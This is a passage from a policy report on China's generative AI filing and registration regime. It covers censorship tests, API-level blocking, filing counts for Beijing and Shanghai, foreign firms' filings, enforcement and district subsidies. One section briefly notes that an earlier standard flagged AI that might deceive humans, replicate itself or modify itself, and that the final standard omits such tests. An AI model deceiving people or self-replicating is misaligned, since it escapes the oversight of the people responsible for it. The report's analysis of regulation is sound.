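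Some censorship also comes from the service that runs the model, rather than the model itself. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence operations, includes 200 prompts critical of China. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of them, separately from any refusals by the company's Kimi K3 model. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found that Chinese models rarely refused ordinary financial questions, and that these refusals depended as much on how the model was accessed as on the model itself.

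Whether a restriction sits in the filters or in the model's weights doesn't show whether the law or the company's own choices put it there. The 90% test applies to unfiltered output, which gives developers a reason to change the model itself. But a model can also pick up the official line from training text that censors have already cleaned, an effect that *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls "censorship bias". *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found a similar pattern in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which leaned closer to Beijing's line when the questions were in Chinese. Comparing the same model before and after its filing would give much better evidence, but none of these studies does so.

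Filing probably increases refusals, since it requires companies to demonstrate them. It is unknown how many more refusals it causes than training data and caution would produce anyway.

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The new standard contains no test of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it might escape human control. Its cybersecurity clauses deal only with attacks on the service itself. For example, they require the company to monitor inputs for malicious instructions and look for vulnerabilities in its software.

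TC260-003 did mention these dangers. Its general provisions told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay particular attention to its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report results on it. The draft national standard, published in May 2024, omitted the passage, as did the final version.

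Some dangerous answers could still count as unsafe under broader headings, such as endangering someone's health or "other content prohibited by laws". But all unsafe answers count equally towards the pass mark, however severe they are. Working instructions for making a nerve agent would count as one of the 100 unsafe answers the Shanghai chatbot is allowed to give, the same as an insult about someone's home province.

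The published texts do not require a test of these capabilities for filing. Officials could include such questions in their own unpublished tests, but the accounts from NetEase and Carnegie do not mention any.

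## What the published lists show, and what filing has meant for companies

Each service that completes filing appears in a public list with its name, the organisation that filed it, the date and the filing number. The entry for Tesla's in-car voice model, for example, gives the organisation as Tesla (Shanghai) Co., Ltd. and the date as 20 April 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

Products must display these details too, but under Shanghai's notices registered apps have to display less. A filed service has to show its model's name and filing number, according to the notice of 11 November 2026 that Cailian Press carried, while a registered app has to show only its launch number, according to Cailian Press' *上海：新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). A launch number alone doesn't tell users whose model they are using, so the CAC's instruction to name the model matters more for these apps.

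Other institutions have started to use the filing details. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, asks anyone who fine-tunes a model whether the original model has been filed and, if so, by whom, when and under what number.

### The counts

| | Earlier count of filings | Latest count of filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 209 (31 December 2025) | 325 (28 October 2026) | 352 (19 November 2026) |
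| Shanghai | 149 (28 February 2026) | 213 (11 November 2026) | 264 (9 November 2026) |
| China | 748 (end of 2025) | 1,245 (31 October 2026) | 955 (31 October 2026) |

The latest figures come from the offices' notices. Qianlong and Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) carried Beijing's. For the earlier figures, Zhitong Finance (2025) carried Beijing's year-end notice, a Shanghai official gave China Daily the February total, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported the national total. Zhitong's English text mislabels the 209 filed services as "registered".

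The two cities had about 43% of all filed services at the end of October. Beijing had 325 and Shanghai had 207, which together make 532 of the 1,245 filed nationally, or 42.7%. Shanghai's figure is the last total its office announced before November, according to Yicai's *上海新增2款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national total may already have included some of the six services that Shanghai announced on 11 November, but adding all six to Shanghai's figure raises the share only to 43.2%.

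The two cities' share of registrations is larger but less certain. Beijing announced 106 registrations in one batch on 19 November, and some of them probably date from before the end of October. Depending on how many do, the two cities had between 53% and 65% of the national total.

China had 302 filings and 105 registrations at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. It added 446 filings and 330 registrations in 2025, and another 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations are now growing faster than filings, which suggests that more companies are building on models that another company has already taken through the full procedure.

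The number of filings rises in bursts, however, so a growth rate taken from any two months means very little. Beijing's total rose from 163 on 11 November 2025 to 209 at the end of that year, then by only seven in the next two months. Shanghai announced 17 filings on 9 September 2026 (Yicai, *上海市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026) and two more a fortnight later. Over the longer run, filings have grown faster elsewhere than in Beijing, whose share fell from 28% at the end of 2025 to 26% in October 2026.

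### What the counts leave out

The lists include only successful filings, leaving out refused applications and companies that gave up. They also omit test results. They give the date of filing but not the date of application, so readers cannot calculate the waiting time. Article 17 of the Interim Measures provides for cancelling a filing, but the offices announce additions and running totals, so a service that has closed may still be in the count.

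Most entries also lack a model version. They give names such as "Apple Intelligence" or "Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant", which stay the same when the company replaces the underlying model.

Officials nevertheless treat the total as a measure of success. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the city's legislature in January 2026 that Beijing had consistently ranked first in the country, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). Earlier that month, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's share of filings and registrations combined at 35%. The city's 209 filings and 147 registrations make up about 30% of the CAC's combined year-end totals. The city may have used older national figures.

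Even an accurate ranking of cities by filings would not show which city has the most capable models. A car assistant that adjusts the cabin and Doubao, ByteDance's general chatbot, each count as one filing. One company can file several services, and several services can use the same model.

The count isn't a good measure of safety either. Every service on the list has passed a review that concentrates on content, but the list doesn't show by what margin, or how the service has behaved since. The total can also rise without any new models. In 2025, according to Cui and colleagues, officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without filing or registration and told their operators to file by a deadline. Each one that complied would have added to the national figures.

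### From the first approvals to the stock market

The CAC approved the first 11 models at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* named Baidu, ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all in Beijing, and SenseTime, which filed from Shanghai. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, was also in the batch, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024).

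These dates suggest that officials had begun reviewing models before the rules took effect. A Shanghai developer passed review eight months before the city's office announced that it was accepting filings. Well-connected companies probably had a head start over those that waited for the announcement, though no published record shows how officials chose the first 11.

Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In its prospectus, Zhipu warned investors about the burden of complying with at least six sets of Chinese AI rules, covering content, data security and military use, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. This account is secondhand, and companies routinely list many risks in prospectuses. The warning shows that Zhipu considered regulation a material risk, but not that filing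 delayed any of its models.

In the summary of its listing document, MiniMax calls itself a "global AI foundation model company" and warns that it may continue to lose money. Less is public about Moonshot in Beijing and StepFun in Shanghai. An entry in the list can show when a company's service completed filing, but not what the company had to change to do so.

### New versions and open weights

Developers release new models every few months, but a "major" change has no definition, so it is unclear when a new version needs a new filing. In practice, a company seems able to keep a service's name and filing number through many updates.

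The Interim Measures do not require filing just for publishing a model's weights. On paper, a Beijing laboratory could therefore release downloadable weights without filing, as long as it did not also run a public chatbot on them. Any company that opened a fine-tuned version to the public would have to file.

The rules are less clear for a company that runs an unchanged copy of a filed model on its own servers. The CAC's wording on registration, "by API or in some other way", could cover such a copy. But the copy would lack the original developer's filters, so a local office might reasonably want to test it again. A cautious company would ask the office before choosing between filing and registration.

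Foreign open models remain risky to build on, even though the 2025 standard no longer requires a filed foundation model. Cui and colleagues, writing after the standard took effect, still list building on an unfiled foreign open model as a common mistake by companies. They advise developers to prefer filed models and to get proof of compliance from the supplier. Local practice may not yet reflect the new text, or they may be giving conservative advice.

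### Apple Intelligence

Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. The Chinese version completed filing more than 20 months later. On 15 July 2026 the authorities announced it among seven services that run on the phone itself, as IT Home's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported. The same day, the Shanghai office listed it as one of two new filings, which brought the city's total to 171, according to Yicai's *上海市新增2款已备案生成式人工智能服务 Apple智能在列* (2026).

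The announcements do not show how much of those 20 months the review took, because they do not give the date on which Apple applied. Some of the time may have been spent choosing and adapting models for China. The case shows that a very large company with strong reasons to hurry can be absent from the list for a long time, without outsiders being able to tell whether the regulator or the company is responsible.

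On 9 November the Shanghai office announced that, since the July filing, Apple Intelligence had added two "settings" (场景), Apple's tablets and laptops, and had completed filing for them. Beijing Daily's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板和苹果笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026) carried the notice, which does not mention desktop Macs.

The wording suggests that Apple extended its existing filing. This may be the one changed filing that the CAC counted for September and October, but the CAC did not name the service. A filing for an on-device service evidently covers particular kinds of device as well as the model, so approval for phones may not extend to a manufacturer's other products. On-device services are becoming a regular part of the lists. The CAC counted three more for phones in its notice for those two months.

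### Mercedes-Benz and Tesla

Foreign carmakers completed filing before Apple. According to Cui and colleagues, the first products from foreign companies to complete it were a Mercedes-Benz assistant in Beijing and, in Shanghai, Tesla's xBot customer service and Volvo's in-car assistant, all in November 2025.

The Mercedes-Benz assistant handles voice requests, navigation and cabin controls, and runs on Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Chinese arm, Douyin. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology expected it to serve 70,000 vehicles a year by 2026. Registration should have been enough if Mercedes-Benz had only passed drivers' questions to Skylark. The company went through full filing, so it had presumably customised the model.

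Tesla returned in April 2026 with the in-car voice model. Internet Info Agency calls this a "registration", but the city total it gives, 158, falls between Shanghai's filing counts of 149 in February and 171 in July, so it was almost certainly a filing. Tesla's first filing evidently did not cover its second product. In both cities the carmaker's Chinese subsidiary filed, so foreign ownership alone is not a bar.

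### Action against unfiled services

The clearest enforcement by either office is still Shanghai's three penalty cases of 2025 against websites that had restored AI functions. The cases were part of a wider campaign against the misuse of AI, in which the city's office also took 54 apps offline, according to the headline of a news report that Cui and colleagues cite. It is unclear from the headline how many of the 54 had failed to file, and Cui and colleagues do not give the size of any penalty in the three cases.

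The table of typical cases from 2025 has none from Beijing. Officials can order a company to withdraw a service without publishing anything, so this doesn't mean that the Beijing office was lenient. The other cases suggest that punishment usually comes late. Jiangsu set deadlines for filing, while in Zhejiang a face-swapping app that had skipped its security assessment disappeared from app stores.

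App stores can also act on their own. Xie and Zhao reported that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, one leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China and pointed them to the deep synthesis rules. Removal from an app store may well matter more to a small developer than a fine.

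### Subsidies for filing

While the cyberspace offices police filing, other parts of local government pay companies to complete it. In both cities the money comes mainly from districts. Cui and colleagues list these schemes, among others:

| District | Maximum payment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shijingshan, Beijing | 10 million yuan | Up to 30% of a year's spending on computing power for a filed model |
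| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area | 1 million yuan | One payment for a new filing |
| Tongzhou, Beijing | 1 million yuan | One payment for a filed service that is in use with good results |
| Huairou, Beijing | 500,000 yuan | One payment to a company with a filed model |
| Xuhui, Shanghai | 5 million yuan | Total for one company's filings and registrations |

Fengtai, another Beijing district, drafted a scheme that would also help companies buy a filed general model and build a specialised model on it. Shanghai's city-wide policy for 2023 to 2025 offered guidance on compliance.

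These payments make the counts harder to interpret. A company with a marginal product may file it because the district pays, and a district that wants to climb the rankings has reason to encourage this. The schemes also imply that local officials think the cost of filing puts some companies off, although industrial policy in China subsidises many things that companies would do anyway.

### Has filing held companies back?

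The best evidence that filing causes delay is the time it takes. Preparation takes about five months, and the average filing then takes two more, even by Beijing's own figure. That is a long time in a field where a model can look dated within a year. The burden is probably heaviest for small companies, because the keyword lists, test questions and legal documents take about as much work however few users a service has.

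The evidence that filing has pushed companies towards business customers or foreign markets is much weaker. Zhipu sells mainly to organisations, often for use on their own computers, and purely internal use falls outside the Interim Measures. MiniMax presents itself as a global company. Both choices would reduce a developer's exposure to the filing system, but business customers also tend to pay more reliably than the Chinese public, and foreign markets are attractive regardless of filing. Zhipu was in the first batch of approvals, so an inability to file can't explain its focus on business customers.

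Filings have nevertheless grown. The CAC completed 133 in September and October 2026, more than half the 238 it completed in all of 2024. Such growth would be unlikely if the system were severely restricting new services. But the figures don't measure how many services companies delayed, simplified or never built, and subsidies and enforcement account for some of the rise.

Filing seems to be a large fixed cost that established developers can absorb and that many smaller ones now avoid by building on a filed model. This favours companies such as Baidu and ByteDance, which can sell access to their filed models.
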